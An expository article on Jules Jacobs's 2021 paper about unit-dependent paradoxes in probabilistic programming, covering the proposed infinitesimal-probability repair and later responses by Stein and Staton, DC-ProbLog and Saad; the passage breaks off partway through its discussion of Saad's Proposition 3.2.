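# Jules Jacobs's POPL 2021 paper on the paradoxes of probabilistic programming

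## The paper and the three paradoxes it describes

*Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) is a computer science paper by Jules Jacobs, then at Radboud University and Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. It is about probabilistic programming languages, in which programmers write statistical models as programs. Such a program makes random choices and records data, and so describes a probability distribution. Jacobs shows that the usual method of running these programs can give different answers when the same heights are written in metres and in centimetres. Jacobs traces the problem to a confusion between probabilities and probability densities, and proposes a change to the languages that removes it.

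The programme of POPL, a leading conference on programming languages, lists Jacobs as the speaker on 22 January 2021. One subject of Jacobs's doctoral thesis, *Guarantees by Construction* (2024), is "paradox-free probabilistic programming". Jules Jacobs is not Bart Jacobs, who is a Radboud professor of computer security and also studies probabilistic logic, according to Radboud University's *Bart Jacobs receives Stevin Prize* (2021).

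### How a probabilistic program takes in data

A probabilistic program extends ordinary code with an instruction that draws a random value from a chosen distribution and an observe statement that conditions the program on data. Conditioning replaces a distribution with the one that holds given that some event occurred.

Jacobs introduces the observe statement with a program that throws two dice, x and y, observes that their sum is 8, and returns x. The most literal way to run it is rejection sampling, which discards any run where the sum isn't 8 and starts again. Five of the 36 equally likely throws add up to 8. Among those, x is equally likely to be any number from 2 to 6, so its average rises from 3.5 to 4. In this reading, an observe statement is a test, and the program conditions on the event that every test it reaches succeeds.

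The words "it reaches" matter when a test sits inside a branch. In a second version of the program, a coin flip decides whether the sum is tested at all. Runs without the test always survive, and runs with it survive 5 times in 36. Runs with the test therefore make up 5/41 of the survivors, about 12%, and the average of x is 3.56. The event E on which the program conditions has positive probability, so the schoolbook formula P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E) applies and there is no paradox.

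Rejection sampling wastes a lot of work when the event is rare; with thousand-sided dice, nearly every run would fail. Most languages therefore attach a weight to each run. The program throws only the first die, x, and multiplies the run's weight by the probability that a second die would show 8 − x, which is one sixth when x is between 2 and 6 and zero when x is 1. The estimate is a weighted average, the sum of weight times result over all runs divided by the sum of the weights. This method, called importance sampling, converges on the same answer as rejection sampling, usually faster. A run's weight is the probability that it would have passed the tests in rejection sampling.

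That meaning doesn't work for continuous data. A measurement from a normal distribution can be exactly 2.0 metres, but this is a measure-zero event, which means it is possible but has probability zero. Rejection sampling would discard every run, and the usual formula for conditional probability would give 0/0. So the languages multiply the weight by a probability density instead, which is probability per unit of the measured quantity. This often works. If x and y both come from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 3, and the program conditions on their sum being 8, the density method gives x an average of 4, which is correct by symmetry.

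Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1 and has units. A density of 0.658 per metre is the same as 0.00658 per centimetre, but multiplying a run's weight by 0.658 gives a result a hundred times larger than multiplying it by 0.00658.

Jacobs describes two attitudes to probabilistic programming. The "pragmatist" regards a probabilistic program as a convenient way to write down a likelihood function, a formula that scores each possible run by its fit with the data. An observe statement then just multiplies the score by some factor. This is soft conditioning, which Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, calls the dominant paradigm in the field. If a programmer writes down a formula that matches no sensible model, the pragmatist replies that the programmer should not have done so. The "purist" wants every program to stand for a statistical model and every observe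 statement to mean conditioning in the sense of probability theory, wherever it occurs in the program.

Jacobs takes the purist's side. The purist's reading also appears in *Particle Gibbs with Ancestor Sampling for Probabilistic Programs* (2015), which describes the observe statement in many languages as equivalent to a rejection criterion but implements it with weights. One has to choose between the two attitudes for heights but not for dice, where both lead to the same number.

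### Type 2: an observation in one branch only

The simplest of the three paradoxes is the one that Jacobs numbers as type 2. In informal notation, where Normal(1.7, 0.5) stands for a normal distribution with mean 1.7 and standard deviation 0.5, the program runs as follows:

```
height ~ Normal(1.7, 0.5)          (metres)
flip a fair coin
    heads: observe 2.0 from Normal(height, 0.1)
    tails: do nothing
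return height
```

A program models a person's uncertain height and, with probability one half, records a measurement of 2.0 metres with a typical error of 10 centimetres. Jacobs ran it with importance sampling in Anglican, an existing probabilistic language. Five estimates of the average height, each from 10,000 samples, were between 1.806 and 1.823 metres. Jacobs then rewrote the program in centimetres, multiplying every length by 100. The five new estimates were between 169.4 and 171.5 centimetres, about 11 centimetres lower, although only the units had changed.

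Jacobs prints only the simulated averages, but the exact values are easy to derive. Before any data come in, the measurement has a normal distribution around 1.7 metres, with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.1²), or about 0.51. Its density at 2.0 is 0.658 per metre. In the runs with heads, the measurement pulls the average height up to 1.988 metres, and 0.658 is the average weight of those runs. The runs with tails keep the weight of 1 with which every run starts, and an average height of 1.7. The weighted average is therefore

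(0.658 × 1.988 + 1 × 1.7) / (0.658 + 1) = 1.814 metres.

In centimetres the density shrinks to 0.00658, and the same sum becomes

(0.00658 × 198.8 + 1 × 170) / (0.00658 + 1) = 170.2 centimetres.

Both results agree with the simulations, so sampling error does not explain the gap. The error is in the denominator, which adds a quantity measured per metre to a dimensionless 1. Terms with different units cannot meaningfully be added. Other units move the answer further. Using kilometres gives 1.988 metres, using millimetres gives 1.7002 metres, and a suitable choice of unit can give practically any value in between.

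The average height is well defined even though the program conditions on an exact measurement, because, as Jacobs points out, the event in question does not have probability zero. A run succeeds if the coin shows tails, or if it shows heads and the measurement equals exactly 2.0. Tails has probability one half and the other case has probability zero, so P(E) is one half and the schoolbook formula applies. Almost every successful run is a run with tails, in which nobody measured anything, so the average height is 1.7 metres, just as it would be without the coin and the measurement. This makes type 2 worse than a disagreement over units, since even the estimate in metres, which looks reasonable, is wrong.

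Many readers will find it hard to accept that the measurement should have no effect, so Jacobs gives a version without continuous quantities. A program counts the heads, h, in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. With probability one half, it also observes that h equals the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a second coin that lands heads nine times out of ten. Although the second count will be close to 9,000, the average of h stays at 5,000 for any practical purpose, because the two counts almost never match. A standard bound puts the probability of a match below 10^-969. The runs that do match have h near 7,500, but they are too rare to shift the average noticeably. Importance sampling and rejection sampling agree here, and no units are involved. With more tosses the probability of a match falls further, and an exact continuous measurement is the limit at which it reaches zero.

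The argument is clean because E has positive probability, but Jacobs does not think the point depends on that. Suppose every run, heads or tails, also records another measurement of 1.9 metres. The whole event now has probability zero, but runs with tails should still dominate, since they need only one exact match while runs with heads need two.

According to Jacobs, other inference algorithms behave the same way as importance sampling, so it is not the cause. Two formal definitions of what probabilistic programs mean, one by Sam Staton and one by Chris Heunen and colleagues, both from 2017, also behave this way. The one exception Jacobs names is lexicographic likelihood weighting, which Yi Wu and colleagues published in 2018. It gets the height program right, but its answers still depend on units for some other programs.

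### Type 1: different quantities in different branches

In the type 2 program one branch has an observation and the other has none. A type 1 paradox arises when both branches have one, but of different things. Jacobs's example estimates a person's body mass index, which is body mass in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres:

```
height ~ Normal(1.7, 0.5)          (metres)
mass   ~ Normal(70, 30)            (kilograms)
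flip a fair coin
    heads: observe 2.0 from Normal(height, 0.1)
    tails: observe 90 from Normal(mass, 5)
return mass / height²
```

Runs with heads now collect weights "per metre", and runs with tails collect weights "per kilogram". The weighted average adds the two together. Jacobs explains that the estimated index therefore shifts when height goes from metres to centimetres, even after the programmer has corrected the formula on the last line. (One of the paper's listings for this program swaps the 5 and the 90, which matters to anyone who wants to run it.)

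Jacobs gives no figures for this program. The average index would be an awkward thing to calculate in any case: a normal distribution allows heights arbitrarily close to zero, and the index then grows so fast that it has no finite average. The probability of each branch after conditioning is better behaved, and shows the same effect. The density of the height measurement at 2.0 is 0.658 per metre, as before. The density of the mass measurement at 90 is 0.01057 per kilogram. With metres in the program, the height branch gets a probability of

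0.658 / (0.658 + 0.01057) = 0.984,

and with centimetres it gets

0.00658 / (0.00658 + 0.01057) = 0.384.

So heads is nearly certain in the first program, while tails is more likely in the second. After a height measurement of 2.0 metres, typical values are 1.99 metres and 70 kilograms, which give a body mass index of about 18. After a mass measurement of 90 kilograms, they are 1.7 metres and 89 kilograms, which give an index of about 31. The unit of length therefore determines whether the more likely result is a tall, thin person or a heavy person of average height.

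This time the schoolbook formula for conditional probability is undefined, because each branch demands an exact match and the whole event therefore has probability zero. Comparing "exactly 2.0 metres" with "exactly 90 kilograms" requires knowing how precise each measurement is. If the height is measured to the nearest centimetre and the weight to the nearest kilogram, the probabilities of the two measurements are about 0.00658 and 0.01057, and the right result is 0.384. If the height is measured only to the nearest metre, the result is roughly 0.984. A programmer who picks a unit is in effect picking one of these precisions, usually without knowing it.

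### Type 3: a change of scale with no branches

The type 3 program has no branches, so branches are not the whole problem. It draws x from Normal(10, 5), observes that a second quantity y from Normal(15, 5) equals x, and returns exp(x). Jacobs suggests thinking of x and y as sound levels in decibels, a logarithmic scale, and of exp(x) as the energy density of the sound.

An engineer might prefer to work with energy from the start. Let a = exp(x) and b = exp(y). Then a and b have the distributions LogNormal(10, 5) and LogNormal(15, 5), since a lognormal variable is by definition the exponential of a normal one. Also, x = y exactly when a = b. The engineer draws a from the first distribution, observes the same value from the second, and returns a. Jacobs reports that the two programs have different expected values, even though they appear to express the same model.

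The paper does not state the size of the difference, but it can be calculated exactly with standard formulas. In the first program, conditioning leaves x with a normal distribution of mean 12.5 and variance 12.5. The expected value of exp(x) for a normal x is exp(mean + variance/2), which here is exp(18.75), or about 139 million. In the second program, the lognormal density at a equals the normal density at x divided by a. This divides the weight of every run by exp(x), which greatly reduces the weight of loud sounds. The variance of x stays at 12.5, but its mean drops to 0, so the expected value becomes exp(6.25), or about 518. The two answers differ by a factor of roughly 268,000.

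Switching from metres to centimetres would not have changed the result here. Without branches, every run has the same observations, so a change of unit multiplies every weight by the same constant, which cancels in the weighted average. The exponential function stretches some parts of the scale more than others, so its factor differs from run to run and cannot cancel. This happens even when the distributions are smooth and well-behaved. Jacobs considers this example close to the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, an old puzzle in probability theory about conditioning on events of probability zero.

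### Whether the programs are simply bad programs

An obvious defence of existing languages is that nobody should put an observe statement inside a random branch, and a language may reject programs that do. Some tools already work that way. Stan, a widely used statistical language, has no random branching. Sequential Monte Carlo, an algorithm that runs many copies of a program side by side and pauses them to compare weights, often assumes that all the copies stop at the same observations.

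Jacobs anticipates this defence and replies with the dice example. When the data are discrete, an observation inside a branch clearly means that the run is discarded if the test fails. The weights are then probabilities, which have no units, and nothing goes wrong. It would be odd to call the same program an error merely because a continuous measurement has replaced the die roll. Jacobs would rather change how the observe statement works on continuous data than blame the programmer. This is a good reply, but it shows only that such programs can have a meaning in the continuous case. It does not supply the precisions missing from the type 1 program. The type 3 program is a bigger problem for the defenders, since a ban on observations in branches would not exclude it.

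A pragmatist can still insist that the observe statement means multiplying densities, which makes 1.814 metres and 170.2 centimetres both correct by definition. Jacobs admits that no argument from inside the language can refute this. One can only appeal to outside principles, such as consistent units and agreement with the discrete case, and the pragmatist is free to set them aside.

Jacobs writes that the unit errors are no "show-stopper in practice", because practitioners can take the pragmatist's view and avoid such programs, and that the problem does not invalidate existing work on probabilistic programming. The paper reports no published analysis that went wrong in this way. But practitioners have to notice such a program before they can avoid it, and the basic algorithm does not help them do that. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige, Yang and colleagues,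 2018) teaches newcomers a version of importance sampling in which the software does not even count the observe statements a run has passed through.

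## Infinitesimal probabilities as the proposed repair

In all three paradoxes, a density replaces a probability that is zero. Jacobs proposes to treat an exact measurement as the limit of ever more precise measurements, each of which has a positive probability. The programmer would specify which limit to use.

### Conditioning as a limit

If E is a measure-zero event, the formula P(A and E) / P(E) gives 0/0. A neighbourhood limit replaces E with a slightly larger event E_ε of positive probability, such as "the measurement is within ε of 2.0 metres". The ordinary formula applies to E_ε, and one then lets ε shrink:

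P(A given E) = the limit, as ε goes to 0, of P(A and E_ε) / P(E_ε).

Both probabilities go to zero, but their ratio usually approaches a definite value.

That value depends on how E_ε shrinks. Jacobs takes this point from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), a draft chapter of a later textbook, Jaynes considers a random point (x, y) in the plane and the event y = 0. The horizontal strips |y| < ε and the wedges |y| < ε|x| both shrink to the line y = 0. The wedges get wider away from the origin, so in the limit they give the density of x an extra factor of |x|. Other shapes could give practically any other factor. Jaynes concludes that "the only safe procedure is to pass to an explicitly defined limit".

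The classic case is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Someone picks a point uniformly at random on a globe, and it turns out to lie on a certain great circle. Symmetry suggests that every part of the circle is equally likely, and this is correct for the equator if one approaches it through thin bands of latitude. But if one approaches the Greenwich meridian through thin wedges of longitude, the density is proportional to the cosine of the latitude, because the wedges narrow towards the poles. The point then has a probability of one half of being within 30 degrees of the equator, compared with one third under a uniform distribution from pole to pole. Jaynes had seen experts argue at conferences about which answer was right, and thought the argument futile because "great circle" does not specify a limit.

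Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, note that almost any distribution can serve as the conditional distribution on an event of probability zero. Kolmogorov had drawn a stricter conclusion in 1933, calling conditional probability "inadmissible" for an isolated event of this kind in a passage that Saad quotes. Jacobs follows Jaynes, and so keeps such events in the language.

### From points to intervals

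The first step is to observe an interval instead of a point. The observe statement takes a distribution D and an interval, and multiplies the run's weight by the probability that a draw from D falls in the interval. That probability is the difference between the cumulative probabilities at the interval's two endpoints, where the cumulative probability at x is the chance of a draw no greater than x.

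In a run of the height program where the person's height is 1.9 metres and the measurement has a typical error of 10 centimetres, the density at 2.0 metres is 2.42 per metre, which is not a probability. The chance of a measurement between 1.995 and 2.005 metres is 0.0242, and it is still 0.0242 when the limits are given in centimetres, as 199.5 and 200.5. The run's weight no longer has units, and the observe statement again means what it meant for dice, which is to draw a value and discard the run if the value is outside the interval.

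One could settle for small finite intervals, since real instruments have limited precision. Jacobs notes that a display of 45.88 might well mean "between 45.875 and 45.885". The instrument's random error is a separate source of uncertainty, which the distribution D describes. Jacobs considers it debatable whether small finite intervals are better than exact values. One practical argument for exact values is that densities are usually easier to compute than cumulative probabilities. Also, a programmer who wants an exact value has no good reason to choose a width of 0.0001 over any other small number.

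The width becomes w·ε, where w is an ordinary quantity, such as 1 centimetre, and ε is a unitless number that goes to zero. One could run the program with ε = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, using the same random draws each time, and see what value the estimate approaches. Computer algebra could in principle find the exact limit, but Jacobs calls that impractical and uses a simple kind of arithmetic instead.

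### Arithmetic with infinitesimals

An infinitesimal probability is a pair, written rε^n, of a real number r and a whole number n. Ordinary numbers have n = 0. A larger n means that the probability shrinks faster. The rules are:

```
rε^n + sε^k  =  (r + s)ε^n       if n = k
                rε^n             if n < k
                sε^k             if n > k

rε^n × sε^k  =  (r × s)ε^(n+k)

rε^n / sε^k  =  (r / s)ε^(n−k)   undefined if s = 0
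```

Subtraction works like addition. When two terms have different powers, only the term with the lower power is kept, since ε² is negligible next to ε when ε is tiny. One could keep the smaller terms too, using whole series in ε, but keeping only the first term is much more efficient because a computer then stores just two numbers.

The probability P(D, (x, w)) that a draw from D falls in an interval of width w around x now has two cases. Here "cdf" is the cumulative probability and "pdf" the density:

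```
ordinary width w:     cdf(x + w/2) − cdf(x − w/2)
width w = rε^n, n>0:  pdf(x) × rε^n
```

The cases are consistent because the density is the slope of the cumulative probability, so for a narrow interval the difference in the first line is close to the density times the width. The density is now multiplied by a width, so "per metre" cancels with metres and leaves a number without units.

In an example with three runs of the height program and a width of 0.2ε metres, two runs come up tails, with heights of 1.6 and 1.8 metres, and keep their weight of 1. The third comes up heads, with a height of 2.0 metres. The density of its measurement is 3.99 per metre, so its weight is about 0.8ε. The weights add up to 2 + 0.8ε, and the weighted heights to 3.4 + 1.6ε. Dropping the infinitesimal terms gives an estimate of 3.4 / 2 = 1.7 metres. With plain densities, the same runs would give 1.90 metres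 when computed in metres, but 170.6 centimetres when computed in centimetres.

Wu, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) had already kept track of powers in *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming*, which introduced lexicographic likelihood weighting. This method gives each run a weight and a count of the densities that went into that weight, and averages only the runs with the lowest count. Their example is a student with a grade average of exactly 4.0, who is equally likely beforehand to be American or Indian. One American student in a hundred has exactly 4.0, the top of the American scale. Indian averages go up to 10, and no single value below 10 has a positive probability, so the student must be American. Ordinary importance sampling treats the American probability of 0.01 and the Indian density of 0.099 as comparable weights, which gives a probability of about 91% that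 the student is Indian. Counting densities corrects this, because the Indian runs have a count of one and the American runs have a count of zero. Jacobs acknowledges that the power n plays the same role as this count, but the width is Jacobs's addition.

### Theorem 5.5 and its limits

Theorem 5.5 of the paper connects this arithmetic with real limits. It applies to any formula f(x) built from constants and the probabilities of intervals whose widths are multiples of x, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. If replacing x with the symbol ε gives rε^n without a division by zero along the way, then f(x)/x^n approaches r as x goes to zero. When n is 0, f(x) itself approaches r.

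The proof goes through the formula piece by piece. A constant is its own limit. The probability of an interval, divided by x, approaches density times width, by the definition of a derivative. When the terms of a sum have different powers of x, dividing by the lower power makes the higher-power term vanish in the limit. The limit of a product or quotient is the product or quotient of the limits, as long as no denominator goes to zero.

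The weighted average in importance sampling is a formula of this kind. Its numerator and denominator have the same lowest power of the infinitesimal, which cancels, so the result is an ordinary number. By the theorem, this number is the limit of the estimates that the same runs would give as the intervals shrink.

The converse does not hold, as Jacobs shows with the formula

x² / ((x + x²) − x).

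This equals 1 for every x other than zero, so its limit is 1. But in the new arithmetic ε + ε² is ε, so the denominator becomes ε − ε = 0 and the result is undefined. Importance sampling avoids this problem because its denominator only adds weights.

Division by zero can still arise in another way, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose that heads leads to an exact height measurement and tails to a yes-or-no test that always fails. Only the runs with heads should count. But a failed test gives a run the weight 0·ε^0, and the addition rule as printed keeps the term with the lower power of ε even when its coefficient is zero, so 0·ε^0 + 0.8ε = 0·ε^0. A single failed run therefore cancels all the runs with heads and leaves 0/0. Jacobs does mention a related oddity, that 5x² + 0·x evaluates to 0·ε rather than 5ε² at x = ε, but dismisses it as harmless for importance sampling because the powers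 in the numerator and denominator always match. Matching powers do not prevent 0/0 when the weights add up to zero. The theorem remains true, since it excludes division by zero, but the program has no answer. An implementation therefore has to drop runs of weight zero before adding up the rest. Wu and colleagues do this by taking the lowest count only among runs with a non-zero weight.

The other gap is that the theorem describes what happens to a fixed set of runs as the intervals shrink, whereas a user wants to know what the estimate approaches as the number of runs grows. Suppose the coin in the height program shows tails only once in a million throws. The correct average is still 1.7 metres, because tails has a positive probability. But a batch of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no tails, and the estimate is then about 1.99 metres. This error goes away with enough runs.

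More runs do not always help. An artificial example, which is not from the paper, shows why:

```
flip a fair coin
    heads: u ~ Uniform(0, 1)
           observe 0 from Uniform(u, u + 1), width ε
    tails: observe 0.5 from Uniform(0, 1), width ε
           observe 0.5 from Uniform(0, 1), width ε
```

For a small real number ε, a run with tails passes both tests with probability ε². A run with heads can pass only if u is below ε/2, which makes its overall chance ε²/8. Heads therefore has a conditional probability of 1/9, however small ε is. In the infinitesimal arithmetic, the density at 0 is zero for every positive u, so runs with heads get no weight and the estimated probability of heads is 0, no matter how many runs there are. The two answers differ because they take the limits, ε going to 0 and the number of runs going to infinity, in a different order.

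Programs like this are contrived, and proofs rule out the problem for more orderly ones. Wu and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the right value when the list of observed quantities is fixed. Saad proves the same for a method that also counts densities and ignores runs of weight zero, in programs where a single function, fixed in advance, determines which random draws are observed in every possible run. Neither proof covers the body mass program, whose branches observe different quantities.

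### What happens to the three paradoxes

The type 2 program, which takes a measurement in only one branch, now agrees with the schoolbook formula. Runs with heads have weights of order ε and runs with tails have a weight of 1, so the average height is 1.7 metres. Jacobs reports that a million runs give an estimate very close to 1.7, or very close to 170 when the units are changed to centimetres. If every run also records a second exact measurement, the weights are of order ε² for heads and ε for tails, so the runs with tails still determine the average.

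In the type 1 program both branches have order ε, so the widths decide the matter. The height interval needs a width of A·ε, where A is a length, and the mass interval a width of B·ε, where B is a mass. Since ε has no units, the programmer cannot leave out A and B. The probability of the height branch is

0.658·A / (0.658·A + 0.01057·B),

with A in metres and B in kilograms. If A is 1 centimetre and B is 1 kilogram, this is 0.384, as before, and it stays 0.384 if the programmer rewrites the lengths in centimetres, because A changes from 0.01 to 1 while the density shrinks by the same factor. With A at 1 metre and B at 1,000 kilograms, it would be 0.059 instead. Lexicographic likelihood weighting cannot make these distinctions: both branches have a count of one, and it compares "per metre" with "per kilogram" as before.

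The program now contains the missing interval widths, but someone still has to choose them, and Saad objects that the choice is arbitrary. The answer no longer depends on the units, but it still depends on the widths, and on Jaynes's view no repair could remove that dependence.

In the type 3 program, with its decibels and energies, the interval widths have to change with the scale. The exponential function turns an interval of width ε around x into one of width exp(x)·ε around exp(x), so the engineer who works with energies should write exp(x)·ε as the width. The factor exp(x) cancels the division by exp(x) that caused the discrepancy, and both programs give about 139 million. With a plain ε, the energy program would still give 518. That is the correct answer to a different question, in which the two energies agree to within a fixed amount of energy instead of a fixed number of decibels.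 Jaynes's strips and wedges differ in the same way.

Jacobs proves a general version of this as Lemma 5.11. Let T be a change of scale, meaning a smooth function whose slope is always positive, such as the exponential or multiplication by 100. T turns a distribution D into the distribution T(D) of the rescaled draws. It also turns an interval I into a rescaled interval T(I), and for an infinitesimal interval around a, the width is multiplied by the slope of T at a. The lemma is that

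P(T(D), T(I)) = P(D, I).

For ordinary intervals, this holds because the endpoints keep their cumulative probabilities. For infinitesimal ones, the density shrinks by the same factor as the width grows. The run's weight is therefore the same on either scale. The language has such transformations built in, so programmers do not have to work out the new widths by hand. Squaring is not one of them if x can be negative, since 2 and −2 have the same square.

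### Old programs, soft conditions and the Julia code

To convert an existing program, one replaces each exact observation with an interval of width w·ε, for some constant w. If every run goes through the same observe statements, every weight gains the same factor, which cancels in the average. Programs of this kind keep their old answers. Programs with different numbers of observations in different runs change theirs. (Jacobs calls these "type 1" at this point, although they are type 2 in the paper's own numbering.)

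This is good news for existing work, but conversion alone therefore does not remove the type 3 paradox. Neither of the two sound programs has branches, so with constant widths their answers remain 139 million and 518. The paradox disappears only if the programmer knows that the two programs should match and rescales the width accordingly.

Some programmers want soft conditioning, for instance to require that x be "roughly" 2. Jacobs finds the usual explanations of this unsatisfactory. One is that a run continues with a probability equal to the density, which makes no sense because a density is not a probability. Jacobs advises programmers to write observe(Bernoulli(f(x)), true) instead, where f is a function with values between 0 and 1. This flips a coin that lands heads with probability f(x), and keeps the run if it does. In the height program, f could be a bell curve around 2.0 metres with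 the same spread as the measurement and a peak of 1. The average height is then 1.74 metres, whichever units the program uses. The condition now affects the average because it is an event with a positive probability.

Jacobs implemented the language as a library in Julia, a programming language for numerical work, and published the code in October 2020 as a single 11.9-kilobyte file. The library takes its distributions from an existing Julia package and adds infinitesimal numbers, intervals and changes of scale. Importance sampling needs almost no modification. The weights are pairs instead of single numbers, and the formula for the average stays the same. An optimised version could abandon a run as soon as its weight becomes infinitesimally small compared with the total so far.

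The library implements only importance sampling, which becomes inefficient when a model has many unknowns. Practitioners then turn to methods such as sequential Monte Carlo or Metropolis–Hastings, which explores possible runs by making small random changes to the current one. Jacobs leaves the extension to these methods for future work.

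## How other researchers received the paper

POPL scheduled Jacobs's talk for a ten-minute online slot in January 2021. On 17 June 2022, Jacobs gave a twenty-minute talk on the paper at PLDI, another leading programming languages conference, in a session for papers from earlier conferences. The abstract for both talks calls having to state the intended limit a "cost" to the programmer. Researchers who have since worked on the problem accept much of Jacobs's diagnosis but look for ways to avoid this requirement.

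### Exact conditioning

Sam Staton, whose 2017 definition of probabilistic programs has the paradoxes that Jacobs describes, later developed an alternative with Dario Stein. In *Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (Stein and Staton 2023; published in the *Journal of the ACM* in February 2024), the programmer can declare that two expressions are exactly equal. Stein and Staton write this condition as =:= to distinguish it from the ordinary test ==, which returns true or false. If x comes from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the line x =:= 40 makes x equal to 40. Testing whether x == 40 and discarding the runs that fail would discard every run. An observe statement is a special case in which the program draws a fresh value and declares it equal to the data.

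Stein and Staton cite both Jaynes and Jacobs on the ambiguity of equality between continuous quantities, which they show with two independent standard normal variables X and Y. Conditioning on X − Y = 0 gives X a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.5, so values near 0 are the most likely. Conditioning on X/Y = 1 gives X the density |x|e^(−x²), which is zero at 0, peaks near 0.71 and −0.71, and has a variance of 1. The results differ even though the two equations have the same solutions, apart from Y = 0. The difference is the one between Jaynes's strips and wedges, since |X − Y| < ε is a strip around the line x = y and |X/Y − 1| < ε is a wedge.

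Stein and Staton avoid limits by working in a small language where all random quantities are normal and a program can only add them or multiply them by constants. The software stores the means and covariances of all the unknowns. To carry out v =:= w, it forms the difference v − w, which is also normal, and applies the textbook formula for a normal distribution when one component has a known value. For X and Y, this lowers the variance of X from 1 to 0.5 and makes Y equal to X. The language has no division, so a program cannot express X/Y = 1. Stein and Staton then generalise the approach, still without densities or limits, using category theory, an abstract way of describing how processes fit together. In the general version, the basic operation fixes one observed variable at a constant, and equality between two expressions involves a further choice, which the normal language settles by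 always using the difference.

In return, programmers can reorder lines as long as no line uses a variable before it is defined, and can substitute equal expressions for each other after a condition. They can write a random walk of 100 steps, then add the observations as a separate list.

The theory does not yet cover conditions inside random branches. Stein and Staton illustrate one difficulty using a program that flips a fair coin, imposes a condition only after heads, and returns whether the coin showed heads. If runs with heads meet the condition with probability Z, the answer is "heads" with probability Z/(Z + 1). This formula works for dice, but if the condition is the height measurement, Z becomes 0.658 per metre and the type 2 paradox returns. Stein and Staton leave exact conditioning with branches to future work, which they say will have to account for the subtleties that Jacobs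 found. Their approach deals with the ambiguity behind type 3 but leaves types 1 and 2 open.

### Infinitesimal numbers in DC-ProbLog

Zuidberg Dos Martires, De Raedt and Kimmig (2023) introduce DC-ProbLog in *Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains*. The language combines logical rules with random quantities and uses most of Jacobs's arithmetic. Its weights are pairs of a real number and a power of ε. The three researchers trace these pairs to Nitti and colleagues, whose work preceded that of Wu and colleagues, but credit Jacobs with the name "infinitesimal number" and refer readers to Jacobs's paper for an intuitive explanation.

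In one of their examples, a ball is wooden with probability 0.3 and metal with probability 0.7, and its size has a different distribution for each material. Someone measures exactly 0.4 centimetres. The density there is 0.768 for wood and 1.728 for metal, and each enters the calculation with one power of ε. The powers cancel, and the probability of wood is

0.3 × 0.768 / (0.3 × 0.768 + 0.7 × 1.728) = 0.16.

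Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues also cite Jacobs on the ambiguity of conditioning on events of probability zero. They avoid it by allowing such an observation only if it compares a random variable with a number. They regard an observation as the outcome of an experiment, such as a tape measure reading. Their rule excludes X − Y = 0, X/Y = 1 and the type 3 program, where one random sound level equals another. It still allows a condition that sets one variable equal to a number, such as Stein and Staton's x =:= 40.

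DC-ProbLog doesn't include widths, which were Jacobs's own contribution. The ball example does not need them, because both branches measure size in centimetres. If one branch contained an exact height and the other an exact mass, adding their weights would mix units as before. DC-ProbLog defines a better zero, 0·ε^∞, which leaves any weight unchanged when added to it. But the printed algorithm starts its running total at 0·ε^0 and gives failed comparisons the same weight. Read literally, it has the fault noted earlier in Jacobs's addition rule, where adding a zero with a low power of ε erases every infinitesimal weight. An implementer should start from 0·ε^∞ instead.

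### Saad's agreement with the diagnosis

Saad, of Carnegie Mellon University, published the most detailed response in October 2026. Saad agrees with Jacobs that soft conditioning can give unsound inferences, and names Gen, Pyro, Stan and PyMC as major languages that use it. In one of Saad's examples, which has neither branches nor units, X is a standard normal variable and someone observes that X² is 4. By symmetry, X is equally likely to be 2 or −2. A program that draws X at random practically never hits either value, so every run gets a weight of zero. Some systems make the user add artificial noise to X², which changes the model. Jacobs's language does not handle the example directly either, because its changes of scale must be one-to-one.

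Saad also has a more basic complaint about densities. Changing a density at a single point does not change the probability of any interval, so the distribution does not determine the density's value at exactly 2.0, and a program whose meaning depends on that value depends on a convention. This can matter in practice, as in Saad's example of a program that draws a variance at random and then observes 0 from a normal distribution with that variance. The average weight is infinite, so the program has no answer, although observing any number other than 0 would give a finite average weight.

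Saad thinks the neighbourhood limits Jacobs proposes have a similar weakness, because they too define a program's meaning at a single event of probability zero.

### Proposition 3.1: the limits and the missing distribution

Jacobs, following Jaynes, defines P(A given E) as the limit of P(A given E_n), where the events E_n shrink to E. Saad states in Proposition 3.1 that if E has probability zero, no probability distribution matches these limits for every event A.

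A simple example, which is not in Saad's paper, shows why. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let E_n be the event that X is within 1/n of zero. These events shrink to E, the event that X is exactly 0. The probability of E given E_n is 0 for every n, so its limit is 0, even though E is the event being conditioned on. The probability that X is within 0.01 of zero, given E_n, is 1 once n reaches 100, so its limit is 1. The limit is also 1 for every smaller positive distance. In a probability distribution, the probability of E would have to be the limit of the probabilities of these intervals as the distance shrinks to zero, which is 1, but the limit computed for E is 0.

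Some events have no limit. Let A contain the values whose distance from zero is between 0.1 and 1, between 0.001 and 0.01, and so on, skipping every second range. As the interval around zero shrinks, the share of it in A keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%.

Saad concludes that the definition yields only "a collection of isolated numbers" rather than a coherent distribution. The proof is sound, but it concerns setwise limits, which require the probability of each event to converge. Weak limits require only that the average of every bounded continuous function converges. In the example, the average of such a function over E_n approaches its value at 0, so the weak limit is the distribution in which X is certainly 0, as expected. Saad also notes this distinction and uses weak limits to connect neighbourhood limits with the alternative theory.

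The troublesome events also have little to do with what users ask, because they concern the exact value of the observed quantity. Suppose every run of the height program measures 2.0 metres. The user already knows the measurement and wants to know the person's height. For events about the height alone, the setwise limits do form a distribution, the usual one with an average of 1.988 metres. Proposition 3.1 gives Jacobs a reason to word the definition differently, but it does not show that the language gives incoherent answers to ordinary questions about noisy measurements.

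### Proposition 3.2: a height or a mass

The other objection is harder to answer. In statistics, an observation is the value of a quantity that someone has defined before seeing the data. Saad calls the function that defines this quantity the observation map. It gives the observed value for every possible run. Proposition 3.2 is that the type 1 program, which observes a height after heads and a mass after tails, has no observation map that works for all possible data.

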